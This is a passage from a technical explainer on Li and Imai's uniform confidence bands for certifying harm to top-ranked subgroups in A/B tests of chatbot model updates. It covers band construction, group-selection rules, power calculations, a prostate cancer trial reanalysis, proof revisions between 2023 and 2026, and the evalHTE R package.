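It might seem simpler to set the intercept to zero. The boundary would then have roughly the shape of a pointwise bound, with a multiplier somewhat larger than 1.645. The trouble is in the smallest groups. UCLA's *MATH 275D notes* (2024) state the law of the iterated logarithm, according to which a Wiener process keeps reaching heights of about

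√(2t × log log(1/t))

as t gets closer to zero. Divided by √t, this height grows without limit. Whatever multiplier the analyst picks, a Wiener process is certain to cross the boundary somewhere near zero.

The ratio of the height to √t grows extremely slowly as t shrinks, from about 2.2 when t is one in 100,000 to only about 3.3 when t is one in 10¹⁰⁰. A guarantee that covers every group size must still account for this growth, and a positive intercept does so by leaving some room at the very top of the ranking.

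For the full error process, which includes a correction for the number of treated users, the law alone is not enough to prove that the best intercept is above zero. Li and Imai therefore require the intercept to be at least ε times the slope, where ε is a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.001.

### Computing the band

The analyst doesn't know r, λ or d and has to estimate them from the test. Li and Imai's algorithm does this with one sort of the data and a simulation:

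1. Sort the users by score and compute their pseudo-outcomes.
2. Divide the ranking into about n^(1/3) consecutive blocks and average the pseudo-outcomes in each block. These averages estimate λ.
3. Subtract each user's block average from the user's pseudo-outcome. The remainders, with a small adjustment for block size, give estimates of r(p) and d(p).
4. Draw thousands of random curves that have the estimated properties of G.
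5. For each slope on a grid, find the smallest intercept that keeps 95% of the curves below the boundary at every group size.
6. Choose the slope and intercept that give the smallest area under the boundary.

A test of 100,000 users would have 46 blocks of about 2,170 people each. The 149 patients in the evaluation part of the prostate cancer trial made five blocks of about 30. Larger blocks give less noisy averages but hide changes in the effect within a block. The proof works if the number of blocks grows with the sample size n but more slowly than √n, and n^(1/3) satisfies both conditions.

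To draw one random curve, the computer generates two independent standard normal numbers for each user, ξᵢ and ζᵢ. If sᵢ is the remainder from step 3 for the user in place i, the accumulated noise after k users is

Xₖ = (s₁ξ₁ + s₂ξ₂ + … + sₖξₖ) / √n.

The same ξ numbers, multiplied by each user's standardised treatment indicator, give the simulated N. They are reused because the correction has to be correlated with the noise it cancels. The ζ numbers produce the Brownian bridge. None of this requires retraining the score or drawing new samples of users.

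Step 5 is an instance of a general technique. Buja and Rolke (2012), in *Calibration for Simultaneity*, describe how to limit the search to a family of nested regions controlled by one number, and then select the region whose estimated coverage has the desired value. For any given slope, the boundaries with different intercepts are such a family. The computer finds the largest gap between each simulated curve and the sloping part of the boundary, and the 95th percentile of these gaps is the intercept. (If that is less than ε times the slope, the intercept is ε times the slope.)

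Li and Imai's software draws 10,000 curves by default and tries 241 slopes between 0 and 6. It gives a warning if the best slope is the largest one on the grid, since a larger one might be better. With 100,000 users, the software checks a billion points for each slope, and storing all the curves would take about 8 gigabytes at eight bytes per number. A company that runs a chatbot could handle this easily, but a test with tens of millions of users would need more careful programming.

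The simulation adds some error. With 10,000 curves, the estimated coverage at a single slope is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. Because the analyst picks the best of 241 slopes, Li and Imai also give a worst-case bound for all of them together: there is at most a 5% chance that the estimated coverage at any slope is off by more than 2.1 points. With 50,000 curves, the number they drew for the prostate cancer trial, the bound falls to 1 point. An analyst using 10,000 curves can guard against this error by calibrating the boundary to 97.1% instead of 95%.

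By default, the software minimises the area in step 6 under the boundary for the running total A(p). Dividing that boundary by p gives the band for the average effect, and this magnifies the intercept most in small groups. A company that cares mainly about small groups can instead minimise the area of the final band from, say, p = 0.05 upwards. This puts more weight on the intercept, so it favours a smaller intercept and a steeper slope. The guarantee still covers groups smaller than 5%.

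### The final formula and its guarantee

Dividing the boundary by p, and by √n to undo the earlier scaling, gives the amount to subtract from the estimated effect:

C(p) = [β₀√v̂(1) + β₁√v̂(p)] / (p√n).

The hats mark estimates from the evaluation sample, and β₀ and β₁ are the values that the search selected.

We can try the formula on the eight users above, with an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 1.8. Eight people are far too few for the theory to apply, so this only shows the arithmetic. The squared differences between the pseudo-outcomes and the overall estimate of −0.5 add up to 350 for all eight users, so v̂(1) = 350/8 = 43.75. For the top half they add up to 197, and v̂(½) is about 24.6. The amount to subtract for the top half is

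(0.5 × 6.61 + 1.8 × 4.96) / (0.5 × 2.83) ≈ 8.7,

so its lower bound is about 3 − 8.7 = −5.7. For the single user at the top, the estimate of +10 has a lower bound of about −18. None of the eight possible groups has a bound above zero.

Li and Imai's Theorem 1 gives the guarantee. Under the six assumptions, and as long as v(1) is greater than zero and the number of blocks grows at a suitable rate,

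P(Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ̂(p) − C(p) for every p above 0 and up to 1) → 1 − α

as the sample grows, for any α between 0 and ½. The limit is exactly 1 − α, so a 95% band in a very large test would be neither too narrow nor needlessly wide overall. The theorem does not say how large the sample has to be before the coverage is close to 95%.

One might object that the analyst has used the test data to choose the boundary as well as the group, and that the same kind of freedom made the pointwise interval unreliable. This would be especially worrying if several pairs of β₀ and β₁ had the same minimum area, since random variation in the data would then determine which pair the search selected.

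Li and Imai's proof shows that such ties are harmless. Suppose two boundaries both had 95% coverage and the smallest area, but with positive probability the error curve stayed below one and not the other. A boundary halfway between them would have the same area and, by a property of normal distributions, more than 95% coverage. Lowering it slightly would then reduce the area while keeping enough coverage, which contradicts the assumption that the first two had the smallest area. The same error curves must therefore stay below all the smallest-area boundaries, apart from a set with probability zero, so the coverage doesn't depend on which one the data select.

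The theorem describes a lower band, the kind a company needs to show that a group is worse off by at least some amount. Applying the same procedure to −G gives an upper band, and applying it to the absolute value of G gives a two-sided band.

### Boundaries with a single coefficient

Li and Imai's Corollary 1 offers a simpler family of boundaries, in which the analyst chooses an exponent κ in advance and the simulation sets one coefficient, γ:

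C(p) = γ√v̂(1) × [v̂(p)/v̂(1)]^κ / (p√n).

With κ = 0, the boundary for the running total is a flat line. As κ rises towards ½, the boundary becomes more like a pointwise bound in shape, which helps with small groups, but the law of the iterated logarithm is again a problem. Unless the boundary is flat, the corollary therefore requires either a floor under v̂(p)/v̂(1), so that the boundary never gets too close to zero, or a minimum group size below which the guarantee doesn't apply.

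The test of 100,000 users shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the effect is the same at every rank, the noise is spread evenly and the outcomes are centred, so that the error is a plain Wiener process. A flat boundary then needs γ = 1.96 for 95% coverage. Approximate calculations show that γ = 2.13 is enough for κ = ¼, as are an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 1.8 for the two-coefficient boundary. These are the amounts to subtract from the estimated effect, in points:

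| Top fraction | Pointwise, one-sided | Intercept 0.5, slope 1.8 | Flat boundary (κ = 0) | κ = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.090 |
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.228 | 0.496 | 0.255 |
| 1% | 0.208 | 0.860 | 2.479 | 0.851 |

The flat boundary is the narrowest of the three uniform bands for the whole sample, but it is so wide for small groups that an estimated harm of 2 points in the top 1% would not count as evidence of any harm. The other two bands are close to each other at every group size.

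Li and Imai found much the same pattern in the September 2025 version of their paper, using a simulated sample of 2,500 people and scores from LASSO. The flat boundary gave the widest band for small groups and a slightly tighter one for large groups. A boundary with κ = 0.499 was about 5% wider than those with an intercept and a slope.

As with the score, a company should choose one of these shapes before it looks at the outcomes in the evaluation sample.

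## Selecting the harmed group, and how small a harm can be certified

The band gives the company a lower bound on the average harm in every top fraction of the ranking. For the top fraction p, it is the estimated effect minus the amount C(p):

L(p) = Ψ̂(p) − C(p).

The company still has to decide which group to report or act on. Li and Imai give two rules for this, one for finding the group with the strongest evidence of harm and one for finding the largest group that meets a standard.

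### Two rules for choosing a group

Under the highest-bound rule, the analyst picks the group size p̂ at which the lower bound L(p) is largest. Among the eight invented users in the previous section, this group is the top five, with an estimate of +2.8 and a lower bound of about −4.2. The top user alone had the largest estimate but a smaller lower bound.

This rule always selects a group, even when there is no good evidence of harm, as with these eight users. The group is certified only if its bound is at least a, the company's tolerance for average harm. Li and Imai's software uses the highest-bound rule and picks the smallest group if several tie. Its summary leaves out the ordinary p-value for the selected group, because it would be valid only if the group size had been chosen in advance.

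Under the largest-group rule, the analyst starts from the tolerance and takes the largest group that meets it:

p̂(a) = the largest p for which L(p) ≥ a.

The bound can be below *a* for some smaller groups, and in a large test it always is for the very smallest. If no group meets the tolerance, the company certifies nothing, as would happen with the eight users and a tolerance of zero.

### Why the guarantee survives the choice

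Suppose the band is correct in a particular test, meaning that Ψ(p) ≥ L(p) for every p. The inequality then holds at whichever size p̂ the analyst selected. If the analyst certifies only groups with L(p̂) ≥ a, it follows that

Ψ(p̂) ≥ L(p̂) ≥ a.

The company can therefore certify a group whose average harm is below *a* only if the band is wrong somewhere. In large samples, this happens in at most a fraction α of tests, which is 5% for a 95% band.

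The argument fails for pointwise intervals, because the bounds for different group sizes can be wrong in different tests.

Because the proof doesn't depend on how the analyst chose p̂, the choice can involve judgement, or a look at who is in each group. The company can also report several group sizes from the same band, or set the tolerance after seeing the results. Li and Imai's proof explicitly allows for a tolerance that depends on the data. (There may still be good reasons to set it beforehand, since a company that wants to launch an update could be tempted to raise it.)

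The two rules also give lower bounds for groups that the analyst did not select. If the band is correct, the highest average harm of any top fraction is at least L(p̂). Under the largest-group rule, the largest top fraction whose true average harm is at least a is at least as big as the one the analyst selected.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 5% error rate is a share of all tests, including those in which the company certifies nothing. The share of certified groups that are mistakes could be much higher. Suppose a company tests 1,000 updates with a tolerance of zero. If 900 of them affect nobody, it will wrongly certify a group in about 45 of those tests. If the other 100 updates each harm some group and the company finds it half the time, it will correctly certify 50 groups. Nearly half of the certified groups would then be false alarms, even though every band had the promised coverage.

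The guarantee also covers only top fractions of the ranking, so an analyst who notices many students in the top 20% cannot use the band to certify harm to those students.

Each band covers one score and one outcome, so a company that wants to check failed tasks, distress and time spent needs several bands. The simplest way to keep the overall guarantee is to divide the permitted error among them. The chance that at least one band is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error rates, so five bands with an error rate of 1% each have a combined error rate of at most 5%, even if the outcomes are closely related. Li and Imai use the same reasoning to combine a band for the treatment effect with bands for characteristics of the selected group, such as its average age. The company would need this to make a joint claim about how much the update harmed a group and who was in it.

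The cost is moderate. For a flat boundary and an effect that is the same at every rank, the multiplier rises as follows:

| Bands sharing a 5% error rate equally | Error rate for each | Multiplier | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 | none |
| 5 (five outcomes, one score) | 1% | 2.58 | 31% |
| 15 (five outcomes, three scores) | 0.33% | 2.94 | 50% |

The shares need not be equal. A company that cares most about one outcome could give it 4% and split the remaining 1% among four others. That outcome's band would be about 5% wider than if it had the whole 5%, but the other four would be about 54% wider. The company has to choose the shares before looking at the results.

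In the prostate cancer trial, Li and Imai computed a separate 90% band for each of four scores instead of dividing the error among them, and they say that the bands apply to each model separately. The chance that at least one of the four is wrong could therefore be as high as 40%.

### A small harmed group inside a large certified one

Suppose an update harms the 5% of users with the highest scores by 4 points each and affects nobody else. The average harm in any larger group is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points divided by the size of the group, so for the top 20% it is

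0.2 / 0.2 = 1 point.

A company with a tolerance just under 1 point could correctly certify the top 20% in a large enough test, even though three quarters of that group would be unaffected.

The table shows what the two rules would select in a test of 100,000 users, split equally between the models, with a harm outcome that has a standard deviation of 2 points on each model among users with similar scores. It uses the boundary with an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 1.8, and assumes that the estimates happen to equal the true effects. (The average effect has to fall continuously for the theory to apply, but a steep drop just after the top 5% would give almost the same numbers.)

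| Rule | Selected group | Lower bound on average harm | Unaffected share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bound | top 5% | 3.7 | 0% |
| Largest group, a = 3 | top 6% | 3.0 | 19% |
| Largest group, a = 2 | top 9% | 2.0 | 46% |
| Largest group, a = 1 | top 18% | 1.0 | 72% |
| Largest group, a = 0 | everyone | 0.17 | 95% |

The highest-bound rule does well here because the harm drops sharply beyond 5% of users. Enlarging the group up to that size narrows the band without changing the average harm, so the bound rises. Beyond 5%, the added users reduce the average harm much faster than the band narrows, so the bound falls.

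The largest-group rule keeps adding unaffected people as long as the group's average harm can still be certified as above the tolerance. More data makes this slightly worse, because a narrower band lets the rule add more of them. With a tolerance of 1 point, the selected group would grow from 18% towards 20% of users as the test got bigger.

The highest-bound rule can make the opposite mistake of leaving out people with milder harm. In the earlier five-bin example, the average effects were +1.00, +0.20, −0.30, −0.40 and −0.95. With the same noise, the highest-bound rule would select about the top 20% and omit the second fifth, whom the update also harms on average. The largest-group rule with a tolerance of zero would select roughly the top 88%, and more than half of that group would come from bins whose users benefit from the update on average.

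A company can guard against the enlarged group by looking at the people it would be adding. The average effect among users ranked between p and a larger fraction q is

[qΨ(q) − pΨ(p)] / (q − p).

If the company has a two-sided band with lower limit L and upper limit U, the effect in this slice lies between

[qL(q) − pU(p)] / (q − p) and [qU(q) − pL(p)] / (q − p).

These limits hold for every slice at once, because they follow by arithmetic from limits that hold at every group size. In the test above, the users between the top 5% and the top 20% would have an estimated effect of zero. A flat two-sided boundary needs a multiplier of about 2.24, which would give this slice limits of about −0.4 and +0.4. The company would then know that the average effect on these users is well within the 1-point tolerance that their group as a whole satisfies.

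Whether the enlarged group matters depends partly on what happens to the users in it. Keeping the old model for an extra 15% of users does them little harm if the update would have made no difference to them, but they lose a benefit if it would have helped them.

### Ruling out harm

A lower bound below the tolerance can mean that the group's harm is within the tolerance, or that the test was too small to tell. Suppose the top 5% have an estimated harm of 1 point with a lower bound of −0.5. With a tolerance of zero, the company cannot certify harm, but the data could be consistent with either no harm or a harm of 2 points.

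To rule out harm, the company needs an upper band U, which has the stated probability of being above the true curve at every group size. If U(p) is below a, the company can conclude that the average harm in the top fraction p is less than a. To certify harm in some groups and rule it out in others, with a combined error rate of 5%, it can use a two-sided band.

In ordinary A/B tests, a deterioration test can be used to show that an outcome got worse, and a non-inferiority test to show that it did not get worse by more than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) reports simulations of both for a "guardrail" metric, an outcome that a company wants to protect. When the true deterioration was as large as the margin and the test had been planned for 80% power, the deterioration test detected it in about 73% of simulations, so a company that treated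 the absence of a significant deterioration as proof of safety would have been wrong in the other 27%. The non-inferiority test wrongly passed the change in about 5%.

Planning for 95% power reduced the deterioration test's miss rate to about 8%. The non-inferiority test's error rate stayed near 5%, because when it is underpowered it tends to fail harmless changes rather than pass harmful ones.

A company can also find that a group is worse off, but by less than the company's tolerance. This happens when L(p) is above zero and U(p) is below a, which is more common in larger tests because they can detect smaller effects.

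No test can rule out serious harm to an arbitrarily small group at the top of the ranking, because C(p) grows without limit as p approaches zero. The upper band also bounds only average harm, so an upper bound of 1 point for the top 20% would be compatible with the earlier example, in which a quarter of that group lost 4 points each.

### What a test of a million users can detect

Suppose a company tests an update on one million users, half on each model. The harm outcome is whether a user has a particular bad event during the test, which about 2% of users do under the old model. The company wants to know whether the update raises this rate among users with the top 1% of scores. How large must the increase be for the company to certify it?

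To find the width of the band, suppose first that the update has no effect at any rank and that the company has centred the outcomes. An event with a 2% chance has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. With equal groups, each pseudo-outcome is plus or minus twice the centred outcome, so its variance is four times as large, or 0.0784, and its standard deviation, which equals √v(1), is 0.28.

When the effect is the same everywhere, the error in the running total behaves like a Wiener process. A flat boundary must be high enough that the process has only a 5% chance of ever reaching it. Once a random path reaches some height, it is equally likely to finish above or below that height. The chance of ever reaching it is therefore twice the chance of finishing above it. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.96 with probability 2.5%, so the flat boundary is 1.96 times the root variance:

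C(p) = (1.96 × 0.28) / (p × √1,000,000) ≈ 0.00055 / p.

For the top 1%, this gives about 5.5 percentage points. The rate of the bad event would have to nearly quadruple, from 2% to about 7.5%, before the estimate reached the edge of the band.

The pointwise interval is far narrower. The top 1% contains about 5,000 users on each model, so the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.0196/5,000 + 0.0196/5,000) = 0.0028.

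Multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.0046, or about 0.5 percentage points. The flat band is therefore about twelve times as wide.

The gap between the flat band's width and the pointwise interval's width grows as groups get smaller. The flat boundary allows the same error in the running total at every rank, and dividing by p makes the band's width proportional to 1/p, while the pointwise width is proportional to 1/√p. Halving the group therefore doubles the flat band's width but increases the pointwise width by only 41%. For the flat band to be as narrow at the top 1% as the pointwise interval is with one million users, the company would need about 142 million users.

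If the true effect equals the width, the company has only about an even chance of certifying that group with a tolerance of zero. For an 80% chance, the event rate in the top 1% would have to rise by about 5.9 percentage points with the flat band, compared with 0.7 points with a pointwise interval and a group fixed in advance. A tolerance above zero increases these figures.

The flat band is even less useful here than its width suggests. If the update raises the event rate of the top 1% by 5.5 points and doesn't affect anyone else, the rate among all users rises by 0.055 points. An ordinary one-sided interval for the overall average is 0.046 points wide, so the company would probably have noticed the problem without ranking users. The flat band could still help if benefits to other users offset the harm in the average, or if the company needs to know which users are harmed.

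A sloped boundary recovers much of the loss, because it is lower near the top of the ranking. With an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 1.8, the width for the top 1% is

(0.5 × 0.28 + 1.8 × 0.028) / (0.01 × 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. For very small groups the intercept dominates, and the width again grows roughly as 1/p.

The company can get a narrower band if it decides in advance not to make claims about groups below a certain size. Li and Imai's corollary for single-coefficient boundaries allows this. With a minimum size of 1%, the boundary can have nearly the pointwise shape (κ just below ½), and an approximate calculation gives a multiplier of about 2.8. The width at the top 1% is then about 0.8 percentage points.

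These are the widths in percentage points:

| Top fraction | Pointwise, one-sided | Flat boundary | Intercept 0.5, slope 1.8 | Minimum size 1%, κ near ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 5.49 | 1.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 1.46 | 54.9 | 15.6 | no guarantee |

The minimum has to be fixed in advance because choosing it after seeing the curve would be another way of selecting a group. It also needs a suitable boundary, as a flat one gains almost nothing from a 1% minimum. A Wiener process rarely reaches its highest point so early.

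The p_min setting in Li and Imai's software only determines where the area calculation starts. It does not impose such a minimum, so an analyst who sets it to 1% will not get the widths in the last column.

All these widths are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users. To get a width of 1 percentage point at the top 1%, the company would need about 30 million users with the flat boundary, 3.6 million with the sloped one and 600,000 with the fixed minimum. The same numbers apply to ruling out harm. With one million users and a sloped upper band, an estimated effect of zero in the top 1% would still be consistent with the event rate having almost doubled, from 2% to 3.9%.

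Most tests are too small to certify harm in much smaller groups. The 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania would be about 700 people in a test of one million. Even if a score ranked all of them first, the sloped band would be about 22 percentage points wide for that group. With 100 million users, it would still be 2.2 points wide, so the update would have to more than double the group's 2% event rate for the company to have an even chance of certifying the harm.

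## How well the band performs, and what changed between 2023 and 2026

The theorem behind the band gives exactly 95% coverage only in the limit of a very large test. For samples of ordinary size, the evidence comes from Li and Imai's simulations and their reanalysis of a prostate cancer trial. They replaced the band's derivation in November 2026, and a group of patients certified under the earlier band no longer qualifies.

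### Coverage in simulated trials

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the formula for the outcomes, so they know the true curve and can count how often the band covers it. Li and Imai used data from a 2016 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC), where statisticians compared methods for estimating treatment effects. The data include 58 characteristics of 4,802 people from a real study. Li and Imai generated outcomes with one of the competition's formulas, in which effects vary widely between people, and added normally distributed noise.

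Li and Imai treated the 4,802 people as the whole population and drew samples of 100, 500 or 2,500 from it. Half of each sample, chosen at random, received the treatment. They ranked people with scores from BART, a causal forest or LASSO, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. A simulated trial counted as a success only if the band was correct at every group size.

The 95% uniform band succeeded in 96.8% to 98.1% of trials, depending on the sample size and the score, compared with 86.6% to 94.8% for the 95% pointwise band. An analyst who used pointwise bounds to choose a group size could therefore have picked one with a wrong bound in as many as 13% of trials. The theory predicts that pointwise bands will almost certainly fail in enormous samples, but the risk grows very slowly with sample size, so the failure rate in these trials was far lower.

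The uniform band was slightly too cautious. Its coverage was well above 95% in every result, and chance typically moves a coverage figure by only about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 trials, too little to explain the gap. This caution is safe but makes harm harder to certify, because higher coverage requires a wider band. For a flat boundary, for example, a band with 97.5% coverage is about 14% wider than one with 95% coverage.

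The uniform band was about 36% to 41% wider than the pointwise one. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a company would need nearly twice as many users to get a uniform band as narrow as the pointwise one. The difference is larger for small groups. In the earlier example of a million users, the sloped band was about four times as wide as the pointwise interval for the top 1%.

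These simulations only partly resemble a model update test. A company may have far more than 2,500 users, which helps, but the harm it measures may be rare. Rare outcomes are much more skewed than the normally distributed noise in the simulations, so the band may need a larger sample before its coverage is reliable.

### The prostate cancer trial

The real data come from a trial of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, that Byar and Green described in 1980. In it, 502 patients with late-stage prostate cancer received a placebo or one of three doses. Li and Imai compared the 125 patients on the highest dose, 5 mg, with the 127 on placebo. The outcome was the number of months until death or the end of the programme, so in this trial a positive effect is a benefit.

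On average, patients on the 5 mg dose survived 0.3 months less than those on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, oestrogen was known to slow prostate cancer growth, and researchers had long suspected that it helped some patients. Li and Imai trained scores on 103 patients, using 13 characteristics such as age, weight, blood pressure and tumour size. They then looked for a group that benefited among the other 149.

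In the November 2026 version, the group that the causal forest selected has a 90% lower bound of −4.02 months. The band therefore does not show any benefit for this group. The data are compatible with the drug having shortened these patients' lives by four months on average, but also with a large benefit, since a lower bound does not limit how large the benefit could be.

An earlier version of the paper was more encouraging. It used the same trial and the same numbers of patients for training and evaluation, and reported these results:

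| Score | Selected share of patients | Estimated gain in months | 90% lower bound | Bound below estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | 18.8% | 27.2 | 2.27 | 24.9 |
| BART | 32.2% | 18.1 | 0.53 | 17.6 |
| LASSO | 91.2% | 1.35 | −6.99 | 8.3 |

These bounds include a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the scores. In the December 2023 version, the causal forest's bound was 4.45 months. With either version's bound, the band gives a statistical guarantee that the selected patients gained from the drug. Li and Imai compared this result with that of Bertsimas and colleagues, who had found a group of similar size with an estimated gain of 18 months but no statistical guarantee.

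Even in these results, the guarantee was much weaker than the estimate. The drug added an estimated 27.2 months of life, but the band supported a claim of only a little over two months.

One reason for the gap is the small group, since 18.8% of 149 patients is only 28 people. Uncentred outcomes also add noise. If patients survived 30 months on average, swapping one placebo patient for one on oestrogen with the same survival would raise the estimate by about 4 months. In a group this small, the number on oestrogen typically differs from half the group by two or three patients.

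### How the 2023 version built the band

The current derivation estimates how errors at different group sizes are related, then simulates curves with the same relationships. In 2023, Li and Imai tried to avoid this step by finding a worst case that would apply to any dataset.

They began with the error in the running total pΨ̂(p) and measured progress down the ranking by the share of the total variance accumulated so far,

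t = V(pΨ̂(p)) / V(Ψ̂(1)).

On this scale, the error in large samples has the same variance as a Wiener process, but its increments over separate intervals may not be independent.

Li and Imai then argued that pseudo-outcomes, once sorted by score, are never negatively correlated with one another. If this were true, separate movements of the error curve would never be negatively correlated either. Slepian's lemma, from 1962, compares two sets of normally distributed variables with mean zero and the same variances. The set with the higher covariances is at least as likely to stay within a one-sided boundary at every point. Under Li and Imai's claim, the error curve would therefore be at least as likely as a Wiener process to stay within the boundary.

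The analyst could then choose β₀ and β₁ so that

P(W(t) ≤ β₀ + β₁√t for every t from 0 to 1) ≥ 1 − α,

and use the lower bound

Ψ̂(p) − (β₀/p) × √V(Ψ̂(1)) − β₁ × √V(Ψ̂(p)).

This was simpler than the current method because the two constants depended only on the error rate and how the analyst measured the boundary's area. The analyst did not have to run a new simulation for each test to find them. According to the theorem, coverage would be at least 95% in large samples.

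### Two cases the earlier argument missed

The claim about correlations is false in general. One counterexample is the earlier case in which every outcome is one half, here with eight users, four on each model. The pseudo-outcome is then +1 for a user on the updated model and −1 for a user on the old one. If the top-ranked user has the updated model, only three of the other seven do, so the expected pseudo-outcome of the next user is

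3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7.

The 2023 proof treated users' pseudo-outcomes as unrelated once the scores were known. This is wrong when the company fixes the number of users on each model, because the pseudo-outcomes are then negatively correlated, so a high value for one user makes a low value for another more likely.

The argument can also fail when the average effect rises and then falls along the ranking. Suppose an update mainly harms moderate users of a chatbot, and the company ranks people by how much they use it. If the sample contains unusually heavy users, the person at any given rank will tend to be a heavier user than expected. The effect will then be lower than expected near the top of the ranking, where more use means less harm, and higher than expected near the bottom, where more use means more harm.

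The 2023 proof correctly used the fact that scores at different ranks tend to be high or low together. But effects are guaranteed to follow this pattern only if the average effect only rises or only falls as the score increases. Li and Imai's current theorem explicitly allows it to do both.

In a large test, the correlation between any two users is tiny, but there are so many pairs that the combined effect of these correlations on the running total does not disappear.

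Li and Imai had illustrated their claim with 10,000 simulated samples of 100 people. The correlations between neighbours in the ranking were never negative, even when the score predicted the effect poorly. But the simulation could not have revealed either problem. The average effect always moved in one direction with the score, and Li and Imai examined people's true effects instead of their pseudo-outcomes, so the assignment of treatments did not affect the results.

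Despite the gap in the 2023 proof, the old and new methods give nearly the same band if the effect is the same at every rank and the company has centred the outcomes. In other tests, the old band might still cover the curve often enough, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### What the revision can and cannot explain

In the current paper, Li and Imai describe new corrections for the estimated cutoff and for the fixed number of treated people, but they do not say why they dropped the earlier derivation. They write in a note on software that the "revised confidence-band formulas" require updates to the code.

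The new formulas may have contributed to the changed result in the cancer trial. Different settings for the causal forest, or a different random choice of 103 patients for training, may also have contributed, because either would rank the patients differently. Li and Imai had warned that the selected group might vary from one split to another. The 2026 bands allow each score the full 10% error, so the change is not due to a stricter correction for trying several scores. To isolate the effect of the new formulas, someone would have to compute both bands from the same scores for the same 149 patients.

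The simulation results also changed in a way that the new boundary alone cannot explain:

| | Earlier version | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% uniform band | 95.2% to 96.1% | 96.8% to 98.1% |
| Coverage of 95% pointwise band | 69.8% to 87.2% | 86.6% to 94.8% |
| Extra width of uniform band | about 25% to 50% | about 36% to 41% |

The pointwise band's coverage rose by more than the uniform band's, even though a pointwise band uses neither Slepian's lemma nor a uniform boundary. Something else must have changed between the two simulations, such as the variance estimates, the scores or the group sizes that Li and Imai checked, so the new uniform band's higher coverage is not clear evidence that its formulas perform better in practice.

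The earlier version also suggested making the pointwise band 50% wider as a shortcut. This gave 96.2% to 98.0% coverage in the simulation, but a company should not rely on it in a large test, because the law of the iterated logarithm rules out any fixed multiple. Even with a minimum group size of 1%, the previous section's calculation for a million users required a band about 70% wider than the pointwise one.

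### Which software has the corrected band

Li and Imai provide the corrected band in evalHTE 0.3.0, a free package for the programming language R. They released it on 5 November 2026, twelve days before the date on the revised paper. Its URATE function computes the band and can also subtract the overall average effect, which would let a company check whether the update is worse for a group than for users in general.

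URATE kept its name when it was revised, so readers of an older analysis need to check which version it used. An earlier manual, CRAN's *Package {evalHTE}*, lists only three inputs for the function: who received the treatment, the scores and the outcomes. The current function also lets the analyst set the error rate, the number of simulated curves and the number of blocks in the ranking. According to R Observatory's *evalHTE*, version 0.2.0 of September 2026 introduced corrected estimates and tests for fixed groups. Its release notes list no change to the uniform band.

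Li and Imai's paper may confuse readers by directing them to a related package, evalITR, which evaluates rules for deciding who should receive a treatment. URATE is not among the 18 functions that pharmaR's *Validation Report* lists for evalITR 1.0.0. The R Project (2026) was checking evalITR 1.1.0 in mid-November, and evalHTE 0.3.0 requires that version or later. A company that wants the corrected band should therefore install evalHTE 0.3.0 or later, not evalITR alone.

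The package is still new. R Observatory counted about 2,600 downloads in a year and found no other packages that depend on it. It also found that automated tests covered only 0.4% of the code in version 0.2.0. Such low coverage gives a company reason to check the results itself, though it does not show that the software is wrong.

### Evidence from other users

Li and Imai produced both the simulations and the cancer analysis. It is unclear whether anyone else has evaluated the band or applied it outside medicine. Any evaluation from before November 2026 would apply to the old formulas.

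A company could do part of this work with its own records. It would take users who all had the old model during some past period, randomly label half of them as "updated", and compute the band from their real outcomes. Because all the users had the same model, the true effect is zero in every group, and any lower bound above zero is a false alarm. If the company repeated this 1,000 times with new labels, a 95% band should raise a false alarm in about 50 of them. Many more would suggest the outcome is too skewed, or the sample too small, for the theory to apply.

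This check covers only the case where the update affects nobody. To test the band when effects vary, the company could add an invented harm to the outcomes of some users labelled "updated". It would then know the true curve, as Li and Imai did in their simulation, but the test would use the company's own users and outcomes.

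## What a group average says about individual users

When a company certifies a group, it knows that the update harmed the group's members on average, but not which members it harmed or how many. A larger test would not settle this, because the company would still see each user's outcome under only one model.

Suppose a bad event happens to 10% of a group under the old model and 12% under the update, and the test is so large that these rates are practically exact. There are four types of user, and the last two columns show two ways of dividing the group among them that both fit the data:

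| Type of user | Event under old model | Event under update | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected, never has the event | no | no | 88% | 78% |
| Unaffected, has it either way | yes | yes | 10% | 0% |
| Harmed | no | yes | 2% | 12% |
| Helped | yes | no | 0% | 10% |

Let h be the share harmed, b the share helped and e the share who have the event either way. The test shows that h + e = 12% and b + e = 10%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h = 2% + b. Since neither b nor e can be negative, the update harmed between 2% and 12% of the group.

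For any event rates p₀ under the old model and p₁ under the update, the same reasoning gives

max(p₁ − p₀, 0) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The term 1 − p₀ appears because only users who would have avoided the event under the old model can be harmed. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) note in *Russian roulette* that estimating individual effects precisely requires several measurements of the same person and strong assumptions about how one treatment affects the response to the next. A company could switch users between two models every week and count each user's failed tasks on each. This would work less well for distress or dependency, which may persist after a user switches models.

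### How user characteristics narrow the range

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the fraction negatively affected, which is the share h for a whole population. He proves that even unlimited data can determine it exactly only in extreme cases, where users' known characteristics perfectly predict the outcome under at least one of the two treatments. Otherwise the best possible result is a range. If μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) are the event rates under the old and updated models among users with characteristics X, the range runs from

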